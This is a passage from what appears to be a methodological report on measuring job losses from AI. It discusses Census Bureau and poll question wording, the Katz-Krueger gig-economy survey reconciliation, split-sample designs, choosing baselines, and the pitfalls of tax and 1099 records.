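The insurer in the previous section bought software to draft claims letters and then laid off 20 clerks. A laid-off clerk knows when her job ended, what she did all day, whether the software had begun to draft her letters and what her employer told her, but she has not seen the budget. Her supervisor knows how the work was rearranged and why she was chosen over a colleague, but may simply have received an order to cut 20 posts. The executive who gave the order knows what else the company was worried about, and is probably the only one of the three who knows about the new office that never opened. Even the executive can only estimate how many clerks the company would have kept without the software.

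Goldschlag considers worker surveys poorly suited to finding the reasons for layoffs. He also expects employers' answers to get worse with time. A company that adopts AI usually changes other things too, and after a few years its managers can no longer tell which change affected staffing. Employers' judgments are therefore most useful soon after a firm adopts AI, which is a reason to ask them now.

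The person who fills in a business survey may not be any of these three people. The Census Bureau mostly contacts companies through email addresses they gave for earlier surveys. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the people who tested the BTOS questions on AI worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. Testing showed that such people would choose "do not know."

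In the survey itself, firms that gave that answer about their current use of AI averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that did not. So the person answering tends to know least at the larger companies, where a single decision can affect the most jobs.

### The Census Bureau's question about staffing

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms about AI and jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the question, which covered the previous six months: "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?" The table gives the results for firms that used AI.

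| | Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | Nov 2025–Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Employment decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Businesses responding | about 164,500 | about 117,000 |
| Response rate | about 16% | about 10% |

Among firms using AI, the share reporting that it had decreased their staffing was tiny and fell slightly between the two rounds. But firms reporting a decrease rose from about 0.13 percent of all firms to about 0.36 percent, because AI use grew from about 5 percent of firms to 18 percent. Part of that rise is an artifact of the Bureau broadening its question about AI use between the rounds.

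The staffing question should have included a "do not know" option. Respondents could choose only an increase, a decrease or no change, and the Bureau's draft, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, has no "do not know" for this question either. An accountant who had no idea would most naturally tick "no change." The Bureau did offer "do not know" when it asked whether AI had taken over workers' tasks. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that only 8 percent of AI-using firms chose it, but those firms had 37 percent of all the employees at AI-using firms. The Bureau could fix the staffing question by adding the same option.

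The two rounds also leave a gap in the period they cover. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the second round began on November 17, 2025, so its six-month question went back only to about mid-May. A firm that replaced its call center in the fall of 2024 could not have reported it in either round.

The effect of the low response rate is harder to judge. The Bureau weights the answers so that the sample resembles all American employers by state, industry and size. Weighting does not help if firms that have cut jobs because of AI are less willing to respond than similar firms that have not. Suppose that 2 percent of responding AI users reduced employment and that the rate was twice as high among the 90 percent who did not respond. The true figure would be 3.8 percent, nearly double the published one but still small. Only a very large difference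 between the two groups could hide widespread job cuts.

Employers were also poor at forecasting. In the first round, 6.1 percent of firms that used or expected to use AI thought it would reduce their employment over the next six months, and 6.5 percent thought it would increase it. Two years later, firms still reported actual decreases and increases only about a third as often as they had predicted them.

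Other evidence from the second round seems inconsistent with the nearly unanimous "no change." *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more parts of the business were more likely to have shrinking employment, even though few firms attributed a reduction to AI. Managers may not recognize AI's contribution when posts go unfilled a few at a time, or firms already in trouble may have turned to AI to save money. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

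### Asking workers whether AI took their job

YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed adults online between July 30 and August 4, 2026, for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). YouGov asked, about the period since 2023, "have you lost a job due to AI," and gave the automation of the person's tasks as an example. About 3 percent said yes and 95 percent said no. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion.

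Dixon, who calls himself a pessimist about AI, was surprised that the 3 percent was so low. But it is very high as a count of jobs, because 3 percent of the roughly 160 million people at work is nearly 5 million. Challenger counted fewer than 200,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026 combined. Its tally covers only announced cuts and a shorter period than Dixon's, but those differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

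Mistaken answers could account for much of the 3 percent, which is about 38 of 1,250 people. If Dixon's respondents gave wrong yes answers at the rate BLS found in 2017, about 31 of the 38 would be mistaken. Nobody knows the actual rate in this poll because nobody reviewed the respondents' job descriptions. Dixon also notes that workers can hardly be sure whether AI was to blame, and 3 to 4 percent said they were not sure on each question.

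The poll misses losses too. YouGov interviewed only people with jobs, so the sample excluded anyone whom AI had put out of work and who was still looking in July or had given up and retired. The question would also miss a clerk whose week shrank from five days to four, and probably a freelance writer whose clients stopped calling, because she might not describe that as losing a job. So the poll may include people whom AI did not displace while missing many whom it did, and these errors may not cancel out.

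### The questions proposed for federal surveys

Congress has directed BLS to track AI's effects on the economy, including job loss and displacement. In spring 2026, nine senators wrote to the agencies urging better data. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), a response from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, provides complete draft questions for two surveys of individuals.

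For the monthly CPS it proposed three questions: whether a person had used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for work in the past month, how often, and whether the employer provided it. The same interview records employment, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare these for people who use AI and people who do not. A longer yearly supplement would cover the time AI saves, the tasks people use it for, and their reasons for not using it.

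The other set is for the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which will start with a new group in 2027. The questions cover AI use at work and in school, the employer's or school's attitude to it, and whether the person expects AI to help or harm their job prospects. Because the survey follows the same people for decades, researchers could later see how those who used AI early fared in their careers.

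But these drafts contain almost nothing about lost jobs. The closest is a question in the yearly CPS supplement about whether generative AI had changed the size of the person's immediate team over the past six months. Only employed people who use generative AI at work would be asked, which excludes team members who had left and colleagues who stayed but do not use AI. Those asked would know whether the team had shrunk but would often have to guess why. It would be better to ask everyone with a job whether their team had grown or shrunk, and to ask about AI separately.

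The drafts also name products, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. BLS traditionally avoids company names because companies come and go and because respondents may think only of the ones they hear. The foundation accepts that the agencies would have to update the list, even though its main argument for federal surveys is that they define things the same way over time. The names still seem worth keeping. The 2017 questions show how poorly an abstract description can work, and most people will recognize "ChatGPT" sooner than a definition of generative AI. Whenever the agencies change the list, they should give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample to measure the effect.

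Some answer choices also need revising. In the youth survey, students could reply that AI will have no effect on their job prospects, but employed people would have to choose between "improve", "worsen" and "don't know".

### A poor question and a better one

Here is a displacement question of the kind that an agency might add to a household survey in a hurry.

> In the past few years, have you or anyone in your household lost work because of AI, such as ChatGPT or other automation? (Yes / No)

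This question has most of the faults described above. One person must answer for others and may not know what happened to them. "The past few years" has no clear beginning, and "lost work" could mean a layoff, a canceled shift or a client who moved away. Because the question includes "other automation," a cashier who lost hours to a self-checkout machine could answer yes. Respondents cannot answer "I don't know." Above all, they have to work out the cause themselves, and the agency cannot check their reasoning from a yes alone.

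A better version of the question separates what people have seen from what they would have to guess. The interviewer asks every adult, with or without a job, and each person answers for themselves wherever possible.

> 1. Since September 1, has any job you were doing for pay ended, other than by your own choice? (Yes / No)
>
> 2. If yes: What were your main tasks in that job? (The interviewer writes down the answer.)
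>
> 3. Who or what does most of that work now? (Other employees / A newly hired employee / A contractor or another company / Software or a machine / Nobody / Don't know)
>
> 4. What reason, if any, did the employer give you? (The interviewer writes down the answer.)

The wording does not mention AI, so nobody can say yes merely because the topic is in the news, and software is one of several possible answers. The fixed date makes people less likely to include a job that ended two years ago, and staff can use the written answers to review doubtful cases, as BLS did in 2017. If someone who used to draft claims letters says software now does that work, the case is plausible, but the same answer from a bricklayer needs a second look. Freelancers would need a parallel set of questions about clients who had stopped sending work.

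Many people who have been laid off will not know who does their work now, and a high share of "don't know" answers would show that users should not rely on the result. The agency should label the result as jobs that ended and whose work is now done by software, not as jobs lost to AI, because the employer might have cut them anyway. The questions would also miss vacancies that employers never filled.

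The sample size is a bigger obstacle. If Challenger's tally for 2026 were complete and accurate, AI would be eliminating about 39,000 jobs a quarter, or one for every 4,100 people at work. A survey as large as the 2017 CWS would then find about 11 such losses each quarter. If just one in a thousand of the other respondents gave answers that wrongly pointed to AI, there would be about 46 false cases, four times as many as real ones. Even with careful wording, the agency would have to combine several quarters and review every case by hand before publishing a total. The answers would be more useful for learning which occupations lose work to software, and what happens afterward to the people who did that work.

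## Compare like with like over time

Even a well-worded question can give a false trend if something else about the survey changes between rounds. The clearest case is the apparent boom in Katz and Krueger's 2015 survey, because they later worked out, step by step, where most of it came from.

### A survey to fill the gap

BLS had no funding to repeat the CWS after 2005. Katz and Krueger hired the RAND research institute to ask the American Life Panel, a standing group of people who answer surveys online, nearly the same questions. In October and November 2015, 3,844 people responded, and 2,194 of them had worked in the survey week.

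In the raw answers, 20.5 percent of workers were in an alternative work arrangement. RAND weighted the answers to match the CPS by age, sex, race, education and income, which lowered the figure to 17.2 percent. The panel still had too many self-employed people (11.6 percent of workers, against 9.6 percent in the CPS). Correcting for that lowered the figure further, to 15.8 percent.

Katz and Krueger (2016), in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, compared this figure with 10.1 percent for 2005. Total employment had grown by 9.1 million over the decade and alternative arrangements by 9.4 million, so alternative arrangements appeared to account for all net job growth. By September 2016, Katz and Krueger had raised the 2005 figure to 10.7 percent because they now counted contract-firm workers in the 2005 data by a broader rule, closer to the one in their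 own survey. This reduced the estimated growth in contract-firm work since 2005 from a fivefold increase to roughly a doubling.

In their first draft, Katz and Krueger raised a concern about how representative the panel was, because 13.1 percent of its workers had more than one job, compared with 5.2 percent in the CPS. They found that contract-firm work had still grown among people with a single job, and they kept their 15.8 percent estimate.

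### How the number spread

On April 1, 2016, Krueger told NPR that "basically all" of the decade's net job creation had been in alternative work (transcript in WUNC, *March Jobs Report Highlights Rise In Non-Traditional Employment*, 2016). He added that companies like Uber accounted for only about half a percent of employment and that the growth of contract firms mattered far more.

The headlines were still about gigs. The Washington Examiner ran *Freelance ‘gig’ replacing the regular job* (2016), and The Week's *America created 10 million new jobs in the last decade* went on to call almost all of those jobs "temporary or contract gigs." The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the study, put alternative work's share of net job growth at 94 percent in its own summary, *Explaining the Growth of the Alternative Workforce*. The summary included the economists' warning that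 small samples made the result suggestive rather than conclusive, but the headlines omitted it.

Skeptics accepted the figure too. A columnist in FA Magazine who had tried to debunk earlier claims about gig work wrote that this one was "for real." The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College asked in *"Alternative Work Arrangements" Now 16 Percent of Workforce* whether the shift was a one-time event or the start of a trend, but nobody had a second survey that could show whether there had been a shift.

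In June 2018, BLS reported that 10.1 percent of workers in its May 2017 survey were in alternative arrangements, slightly down from 10.7 percent in 2005. Peña (2018), writing for a group that promotes job training, called the decline surprising in *BLS Survey on Contingent Workforce Reveals more Continuity than Change*.

### Where the five points went

Katz and Krueger then tried to reconcile their 15.8 percent with the official result. The difference was too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error around 15.8 percent in a simple random sample of 2,194 workers is about 1.5 points either way.

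Katz and Krueger's CWS figures differ slightly from the ones BLS publishes because they first had to make the two surveys comparable. BLS covers all employed people aged 16 and over, including those absent from work in the survey week. It counts contract-firm workers only if they usually serve one customer at that customer's workplace. Katz and Krueger limited the CWS to people aged 18 and over who had worked in the survey week, and dropped the restriction on contract-firm workers. This gave 10.8 percent for 2005 and 10.5 percent for 2017. When they applied BLS's rules, they matched its published numbers exactly.

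That left a gap of 5.3 points between the 2015 panel and the 2017 CWS. Katz and Krueger explained just over four of them.

| Step | Change in points | Percent in alternative arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 panel, as first reported | | 15.8 |
| Reweight for people with more than one job | −2.1 | 13.7 |
| Allow for proxy responses in the CWS | −1.5 | 12.2 |
| Allow for the weaker labor market in 2015 | −0.6 | 11.6 |
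| Unexplained | −1.1 | 10.5 (2017 CWS, recomputed) |

The largest step dealt with the problem they had noticed in 2016. They gave less weight to panel members with several jobs, so that their share matched the 5.2 percent in the CPS, and the estimate fell to 13.7 percent. This correction may be slightly too large, because the CPS misses some second jobs.

Panel members answered only for themselves, but about half the answers in the CWS are proxy responses, which one member of a household gives for another. In 2017, 11.8 percent of people who answered for themselves were in alternative arrangements, compared with 8.9 percent of those for whom somebody else answered. If proxy responses cause the whole 2.9-point difference, they lower the CWS figure by about 1.5 points. But freelancers who work at home may be more likely to pick up when an interviewer calls, in which case part of the difference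 is real. In earlier rounds, a gap of about two points remained after Katz and Krueger adjusted for education, experience, race and sex. That gap could still be partly real, because none of those characteristics shows who was at home.

To adjust for the business cycle, they fitted an equation to the six CWS rounds from 1995 to 2017. The share of workers in alternative arrangements was 0.9 points higher for each extra point of unemployment, and it also rose by 0.06 points a year. Unemployment was 5.0 percent when the panel answered and 4.3 percent in May 2017. By this equation, that 0.7-point difference would raise the panel's share by about 0.6 points. Similarly, between 1997 and 1999 unemployment fell by 0.8 points and the share in alternative arrangements fell by 0.6.

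Six surveys are very few for estimating an equation like this, and it predicted the next one poorly. Unemployment fell another 0.8 points between the 2017 survey and July 2023, to 3.5 percent. The version that Katz and Krueger fitted to BLS's published figures implies that the published share should have fallen by about 0.4 points, but it was 10.1 percent both times. BLS had also changed some questions, which may explain part of the error.

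Katz and Krueger did not quantify the last problem, which concerns the panel's older members. Even after the reweighting, 21.5 percent of panel workers aged 55 to 75 were in alternative arrangements, more than seven points above the 2017 CWS figure. The gap was about two points for workers aged 25 to 54 and half a point for the youngest. Katz and Krueger suspected that online panels represent older Americans especially badly. Older workers may account for much of the unexplained 1.1 points.

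The revised rise since 2005 was one to two points instead of five. Among people who answered for themselves, the share in alternative work arrangements was 11.8 percent in the 2005 CWS and 13.7 percent in the reweighted 2015 panel, a rise of 1.9 points. If proxy responses are accurate, the 2005 figure is 10.8 percent and the rise is 2.9 points, so the revised estimate depends on its least certain step, the assumption that proxy responses are inaccurate.

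Reporters in January 2019 mostly blamed the economy. Sherman (2019), in *The Gig Economy Never Really Happened, Say the Economists Who Predicted It*, attributed the error to inadequate data and the recession. Mother Jones' *The Gig Economy Is a Big Nothingburger* (2019) carried the explanation that gig work had looked swollen "largely" because the labor market was so weak. The weak labor market accounts for only 0.6 of the 5.3 points in the reconciliation, and only in the comparison with 2017. Unemployment was higher in February 2005 (5.4 percent) than in late 2015, so it cannot explain any of the supposed rise between those dates. Katz and Krueger (2017) had already calculated that higher unemployment could account for only about 0.4 points of that rise.

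In an article carried by Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic described how the gig economy had become conventional wisdom. She suggested that investors and journalists tend to live in the big coastal cities where app work is most common. The original study, eventually published in a journal as *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger 2019), described the 2015 share of workers in these arrangements as "possibly as high as 15.8 percent."

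### What a series needs

Katz and Krueger concluded that measuring change requires keeping the questionnaire, interview method and sample design the same. A survey that overstates the level by the same amount every time still measures change correctly, so they suggested running the RAND survey again. Its 15.8 percent was a poor estimate of the level in 2015, but a second round with the same panel and questions would have shown which way the share was moving.

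Their proposal that BLS consider accepting only people's own answers is harder to reconcile with this principle. The change would probably give a more accurate level, but it would also immediately raise the figure by more than a percentage point. BLS knows who answered for themselves in each earlier round, so it could avoid a false jump by publishing the figures for those people. Among them, the share was 10.9 percent in 1995 and 11.8 percent in both 2005 and 2017.

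The twelve-year gap in the CWS did the most damage. If BLS had run the survey in 2009 and 2013, Katz and Krueger would have had no reason to run their own, and if they had, their figure of 15.8 percent would have looked odd beside the official results. The Census Bureau's detailed questions about AI and staffing have a similar weakness, since firms have answered them in only two rounds, two years apart. Goldschlag recommends asking them every year. That would cost more, but when a series is interrupted, people rely on whatever other estimates are available.

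The sample frame, the list or group from which a survey draws its respondents, also has to stay the same. Comparing the 10 percent of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's BTOS in September 2025 with the executive survey's 78 percent that November would repeat the 2015 mistake on a larger scale. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees gave about 90 percent of the responses in BTOS but 38 percent in the executive survey. The 78 percent figure also weights firms by number of employees, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, while the BTOS figure is a share of firms.

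Adjusting an AI indicator for the business cycle will be difficult. Suppose employers blame AI for one in ten of the jobs they cut. If a recession doubles job cuts and that share stays the same, the count of AI job losses will double even if AI is replacing no more workers than before. Katz and Krueger needed 22 years of surveys to estimate even a rough correction, and no AI series is nearly that long. Until one is, a publisher can at least report total job cuts and the unemployment rate beside the AI count, so readers can see whether all three rose together.

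### The Census Bureau changes its question

The Census Bureau had good reason to widen its BTOS question about AI use in November 2025, from producing goods or services to any business function. But the change means that earlier and later figures in the main official series on AI use in business are not directly comparable.

Measured AI use rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November by Goldschlag's figures, and some of that increase was real growth. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last stretch of the old series. At that pace, use would have grown about 0.7 points in two months, so the survey's new wording produced roughly nine-tenths of the jump. Under the new wording, use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at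 Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Someone who draws one line through the data from before and after the question changed will wrongly conclude that AI use nearly doubled in a few weeks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), several papers treated the low figures from before the change as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms, when the figures were low in large part because the question was narrow.

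The St. Louis Fed's economists tried to convert the old figures using European data. European statisticians ask firms about AI use for any purpose and separately about use in production, and the first figure is on average five times the second. From this relationship the economists estimated that 34 percent of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, when the old question gave 7 percent. The same method gives 45 percent for October 2025, but the new American question gave 17 percent. The conversion factor from the European survey did not work for the American one, possibly because the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

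One factor does not fit every American industry either. Allen calculates that the new wording raised measured use by 47 percent in professional services, which include law and accounting firms, and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

### How a split sample would have joined the series

The Census Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording by using both versions at once. BLS and the Bureau ran a parallel survey like this in 1992 and 1993 to find out how a redesign of the CPS would change the unemployment rate. The Bureau also had time to plan a test for BTOS. Its 2025 request to the White House budget office, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, included the finished and tested questions for the longer AI supplement that it launched that November.

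The Bureau surveys its 1.2 million firms in six panels of 200,000, one every two weeks, and Allen reports about 20,000 answers a round in late 2025. It could have sent the old question to a random half of each panel and the new question to the other half. Suppose in one round 1,000 of 10,000 firms say yes to the old question and 1,700 of 10,000 say yes to the new one. The two halves differ only in the wording, so the new wording raises the share of yes answers by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. After twelve weeks, when all six panels had taken part, each version would have about 60,000 answers and the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points. The Bureau's weights would widen these margins somewhat.

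If only half the firms answered the new question, the margin of error on the headline figure for one round would grow slightly, from about 0.5 to 0.7 points. Figures for single states and industries would lose more precision.

The Bureau could use both results to convert the old figures to the new basis, but it would have to choose a method. At the beginning of 2024, 4.6 percent of firms used AI as measured by the old question. Multiplying by 1.7, the ratio between the two results, gives 7.8 percent on the new basis, while adding the 7-point difference gives 11.6 percent. Between the beginning of 2024 and November 2025, AI use more than doubled by the first method but grew by less than half by the second.

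Splitting the sample in a single season cannot show which method is better, because it measures the gap only once. The Bureau could track how the gap changes by continuing to ask a random tenth of the sample the old question for another year or two. That would bring in about 12,000 answers every twelve weeks, enough to estimate the old figure to within about half a point. For 2023 and 2024, the Bureau should publish both conversions.

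The Bureau can still roughly link the old and new figures. Its supplement of November 2025 to February 2026 asked firms about each business function separately, including producing goods and providing services. Counting the firms that said yes to either would come close to the old definition. But the supplement's questions covered six months, whereas the regular question covers two weeks, so the match would not be exact.

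The break also affects the evidence on jobs. In Tabarrok's table in the previous section, the share of AI-using firms that said AI had reduced their employment fell from 2.6 to 2.0 percent between the two supplements, but the second group includes many firms that the old question would have left out. If none of those firms had cut jobs, the comparable rate rose to 3.4 percent, because all the cuts came from the other 10 in every 17 firms. If the added firms were more likely to cut jobs than the rest, perhaps because they had automated customer service and nothing else, the comparable rate was below 2.0 percent. Tabarrok also notes that among firms where AI had taken over some tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, a comparison that spans the same break.

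### Choosing a baseline

The same data can show a rise or a fall, depending on the starting year. In Katz and Krueger's recomputed CWS figures, the share of workers in alternative arrangements fell from 10.8 percent in 2005 to 10.5 percent in 2017. Measured from the average of 1999 and 2001, it rose from 9.5 to 10.5 percent. They considered the second comparison fairer because unemployment averaged 4.3 percent in those two earlier surveys and was 4.3 percent again in 2017, compared with 5.4 percent in 2005. That is a good reason, but they gave it after the results were known, and someone who preferred the first comparison could point out that 2005 was the last survey before the gig apps arrived.

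The same choice arises with AI indicators. The specification earlier in this report counts the jobs lost in each quarter, so the count itself needs no baseline. But any measure that tracks the level of employment, for instance in occupations where AI can do much of the work, needs one. Suppose an index of employment in those occupations was 100 in 2019, rose to 112 in the hiring boom of 2022 and is 106 now. Employment has risen 6 percent since 2019 and fallen 5 percent since 2022. Both figures are accurate, but an AI company would quote the first and a union the second.

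November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is a poor starting point because it falls close to the hiring boom, so an ordinary return to normal would look like displacement. Goldschlag also cites two studies that found the decline in exposed jobs had begun before then, which a series starting at the release would not show. Starting in 2019 avoids both problems, but the pandemic and the spread of remote work have since changed office jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

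On balance, 2019 is the better main baseline, because a series that begins there shows what was happening before ChatGPT. The publisher should use the average for the whole year, since one month can be unusual, and add a second comparison with the twelve months ending in October 2022. If the two comparisons point in different directions, readers need to know that before they draw a conclusion about AI.

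The publisher should announce both baselines, and the reasons for them, before calculating any results. Otherwise critics can reasonably suspect that the publisher chose the baselines after seeing the results, and the publisher will have no way to prove them wrong. If a baseline later has to change, the publisher should apply the new one to the whole series and keep publishing the old version alongside it for at least a year.

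## Use tax and payroll records, and know what they record

Researchers who distrust survey answers often turn to records that governments keep for other purposes. In the United States, tax records and survey data on self-employment moved in opposite directions between 2000 and 2016. People who work for themselves without incorporating report their business income on Schedule C of their tax return. Katz and Krueger calculated that these filings rose from 12.9 percent of total employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016. Over the same period, the share of workers whom the CPS counted as self-employed and unincorporated fell from 7.5 to 6.3 percent.

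The tax figure should be higher, because the CPS covers a person's main job in one week and a Schedule C covers any business income in a whole year. That doesn't explain why the tax figure rose while the CPS figure fell. In a yearly supplement to the CPS, people report all their income from the previous calendar year, including side work, and Abraham and colleagues found no clear trend there either. Incorporation explains only a little of the fall, since the incorporated self-employed went from 3.3 percent of workers in 2000 to 3.7 percent in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A popular explanation was that tax records included gig work that people did not mention to interviewers.

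### Checking the same people twice

The best way to test that explanation is to compare what the same person told the interviewer and the tax authorities. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) did this for 1996 to 2015 in *Reconciling Survey and Administrative Measures of Self-Employment*. The Census Bureau replaces Social Security numbers with an encrypted identifier, which the researchers used to match people's answers in the yearly supplement to their wage and self-employment earnings records at the Social Security Administration. The matched sample had between 65,000 and 140,000 cases a year. In the early years the Bureau had no identifier for 20 to 30 percent of respondents, so the researchers gave more weight to similar people who had one.

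On average, 16.4 million people a year had self-employment income in the tax records and 11.3 million reported some in the survey, but only 5.5 million were in both groups. Two-thirds of the people with self-employment income in the tax records reported none in the survey, and about half of those who reported some in the survey had none in the tax records.

For 2015, Abraham and colleagues estimated that the survey had missed the self-employment of 9.1 million people altogether. Adding them would have raised the survey's count of self-employed people by almost 80 percent. Of the 9.1 million, 6.3 million had told the interviewer about a wage job but not about their self-employment, and 2.8 million had reported no earnings at all. The 9.1 million do not include the 5 million people mentioned earlier, who called themselves employees in the survey but had only self-employment income on their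 tax returns. Conversely, 4.8 million people reported self-employment income to the interviewer that did not appear in their tax records.

The gap widened because a growing number of people appeared as self-employed only in the tax records. Of this group's growth, 43 percent came from unreported second jobs, 34 percent from people whom the survey recorded as employees, and 24 percent from people who reported no earnings in the survey. Students and retirees were especially likely to be in the last group, presumably because they did not think of themselves as working. The jobs missing from the survey brought in about $10,000 a year on average, and that figure did not fall over time.

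Changes in who was self-employed and how much they earned explain only 16 percent of the growth. So either people had become worse at telling interviewers about the same kind of work, or more likely to report it on their tax returns.

### A reason to report

Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, found that much of the change was in tax reporting. They used all US tax returns, which taxpayers file, and the forms on which businesses report their payments to workers. Interpreting these records requires knowing who filled in each form.

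| Form | Who files it | When |
|---|---|---|
| W-2 | The employer | It pays an employee $600 or more in a year |
| 1099-MISC (1099-NEC since 2020) | The business that hired a contractor | It pays the contractor $600 or more in a year |
| 1099-K | A payment company or online platform | Payments to one recipient pass a limit, which was $20,000 a year under the federal rule in the years studied |
| Schedule C | The self-employed person | They have business income, even if expenses cancel it out |
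| Schedule SE | The self-employed person | They earn $433 or more after expenses |

If firms had been replacing employees with contractors, the number of people with 1099 forms would have risen along with the number reporting self-employment. It did rise in the early 2000s, but then stayed roughly level until 2014 while the number reporting self-employment kept climbing. After 2014, platform work grew quickly while self-employment filings leveled off.

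The growth in filings came mainly from parents with low wages, who had a financial reason to file. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a federal payment that low earners claim on their tax returns. Up to a certain income, called the phase-in range, the credit grows with each extra dollar a person earns. A parent in that range with one child could gain up to 31 cents for each dollar of self-employment income they reported, even after paying self-employment tax. Childless people and parents with higher wages would owe tax on the same dollar. Among EITC recipients with children, the share reporting self-employment rose from about 14 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent by 2010. There was no such rise among parents whose wages were just above the phase-in range.

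This pattern could reflect more work as well as changes in reporting, because the credit rewards actual work and might have led low-wage parents to take on more side jobs. To separate the two explanations, Garin and colleagues compared people whose first child was born just before the end of a year with those whose first child was born just after.

Suppose two women each earned $8,000 at a supermarket in 2014 and another $1,000 cutting neighbors' hair. One gave birth on December 22 and the other on January 9. A child born by December 31 counts toward the credit for the whole year, so the first woman could gain about $310 by reporting the haircut income, while the second would owe at least $140 for doing so. Neither could have known exactly when her baby would arrive until her year's work was done. If women like the first report self-employment more often, the difference must come from what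 they report rather than how much they worked.

Parents timing births to get the credit could distort the comparison, so Garin and colleagues left out births within three days of New Year and checked for signs of timing. Parents on either side of the cutoff had the same wages and the same chance of having a 1099 form from a firm, and they had been equally likely to report self-employment in the previous tax year.

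In the 2022 draft of the study, which covers births around the end of each year from 2011 to 2018, about 7.2 percent of parents of January babies reported self-employment income for the year before the birth. A December birth raised the rate by 1.3 points. It raised the rate by 4.6 points, from a base of 10.8 percent, among parents with wages below the top of the phase-in range, and had no effect among parents with higher wages. The effect for low-wage parents grew from about one point in 2000 to six by 2015, and most of this growth came before Congress made the credits more generous in 2009. The effect was larger in areas where more people already reported exactly the income that yields the largest credit, which suggests that knowledge of the rules was spreading through neighbors or local tax preparers.

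The comparison of births is convincing about the parents it covers, but it explains only a minority of the national rise. The draft also gave a larger estimate, that reporting behavior accounts for as much as 59 percent of the growth in self-employment. Garin and colleagues calculated this by supposing that parents eligible for the credit had reported self-employment as often as childless people with similar wages. Their method assumes the two groups would otherwise have worked for themselves equally often, which the comparison of births cannot test. The abstract of the 2024 version does not give this figure and describes reporting as "a major driver" of the discrepancy.

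A separate Census Bureau paper, *Self-Employment Income Reporting on Surveys* (2023), supports the idea that the incentive matters. It found that many self-employed people reported income to the tax authorities right at the point where the credit reaches its maximum. The same people's survey answers showed no such cluster. They also reported 40 percent more income to the survey than appeared in their tax records, after an adjustment for differences that wage earners showed too. So the tax records include more self-employed people than the survey does but less of their income.

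Some of the extra filers may have invented the work. Tax officials audited random samples of returns for 2001 and for 2006 to 2014, and in 2001 they found almost nobody who had invented self-employment. By the end of the period the share had risen by about one percentage point among people with a reason to do it, and not among others. That is only a fifth of the rise in reporting measured using the births for the same group. The rest may be real work, such as haircuts and babysitting, that people had previously left off their returns. Abraham and colleagues therefore think the earlier tax figures were too low, not that the 2015 figure was too high. Apart from the invented jobs, that seems right. The survey misses millions of people who do some self-employed work, but the tax data greatly exaggerate how fast their number grew.

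Someone tracking AI displacement could make the same mistake with self-employment filings. Filings used to rise in recessions, and the 2022 draft attributes all of that pattern to changes in reporting rather than to laid-off workers turning to freelance work. Falling wages probably move more parents into the income range where they gain money by reporting side income. If AI lowered clerks' wages, self-employment filings could rise in the same way, and an analyst might mistake clerks who had only started to declare their weekend work for displaced clerks who had become freelancers.

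### What platforms and firms report

The 1099 forms avoid this problem because the payer fills them in, and a contractor's tax credit does not affect what the payer reports. They show a modest rise in contract work. Katz and Krueger cite a study of tax records by Brett Collins and colleagues, in which the share of earners with this kind of income rose from 9.9 percent in 2000 to 11.8 percent in 2016. More than half of the growth came from online labor platforms, nearly all of it after 2013. The growth was in side income of less than $2,500 a year. The share of workers who earned at least $15,000 from contracting or self-employment as their main source of income did not rise noticeably.

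The rules on who must get a form affect small sums most. Garin and colleagues explain that the federal limit for the 1099-K made little difference in practice before 2017, which suggests that platforms were sending forms to smaller earners anyway. For 2017 and 2018, Garin and colleagues estimated the growth using data from Massachusetts and Vermont, which had introduced a $600 limit under state law, rather than the national count of these forms.

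Suppose a delivery app has 1,000 drivers, of whom 50 earn more than $20,000 a year and 700 earn between $600 and $20,000. If the app sends a tax form to everyone who earns more than $600, the tax data include 750 drivers. If it then sends only the forms the law requires, for drivers earning more than $20,000, the data include 50, although no driver has quit. A national series would show a sharp fall in gig work that year.

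A 1099 form also records gross pay, before expenses. Platform workers typically deduct more than half of what they receive, mostly for costs such as fuel. A driver who receives $900 and spends $500 gets a 1099 but has $400 left, less than the $433 that requires a Schedule SE. This partly explains why platform work could grow after 2014 without raising self-employment filings. Households also don't have to file a 1099 for people they pay, so a gardener with twenty private customers may receive none.

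Analysts can reduce the distortion from changes in the reporting limit by taking the highest limit that applied in any year and counting only payments above it in every year. With the 1099-K, this would leave only people who earn more than $20,000, which excludes most gig workers but gives a consistent trend for the rest. Researchers who need to include small earners can use data from states that set a much lower limit, as Garin and colleagues did.

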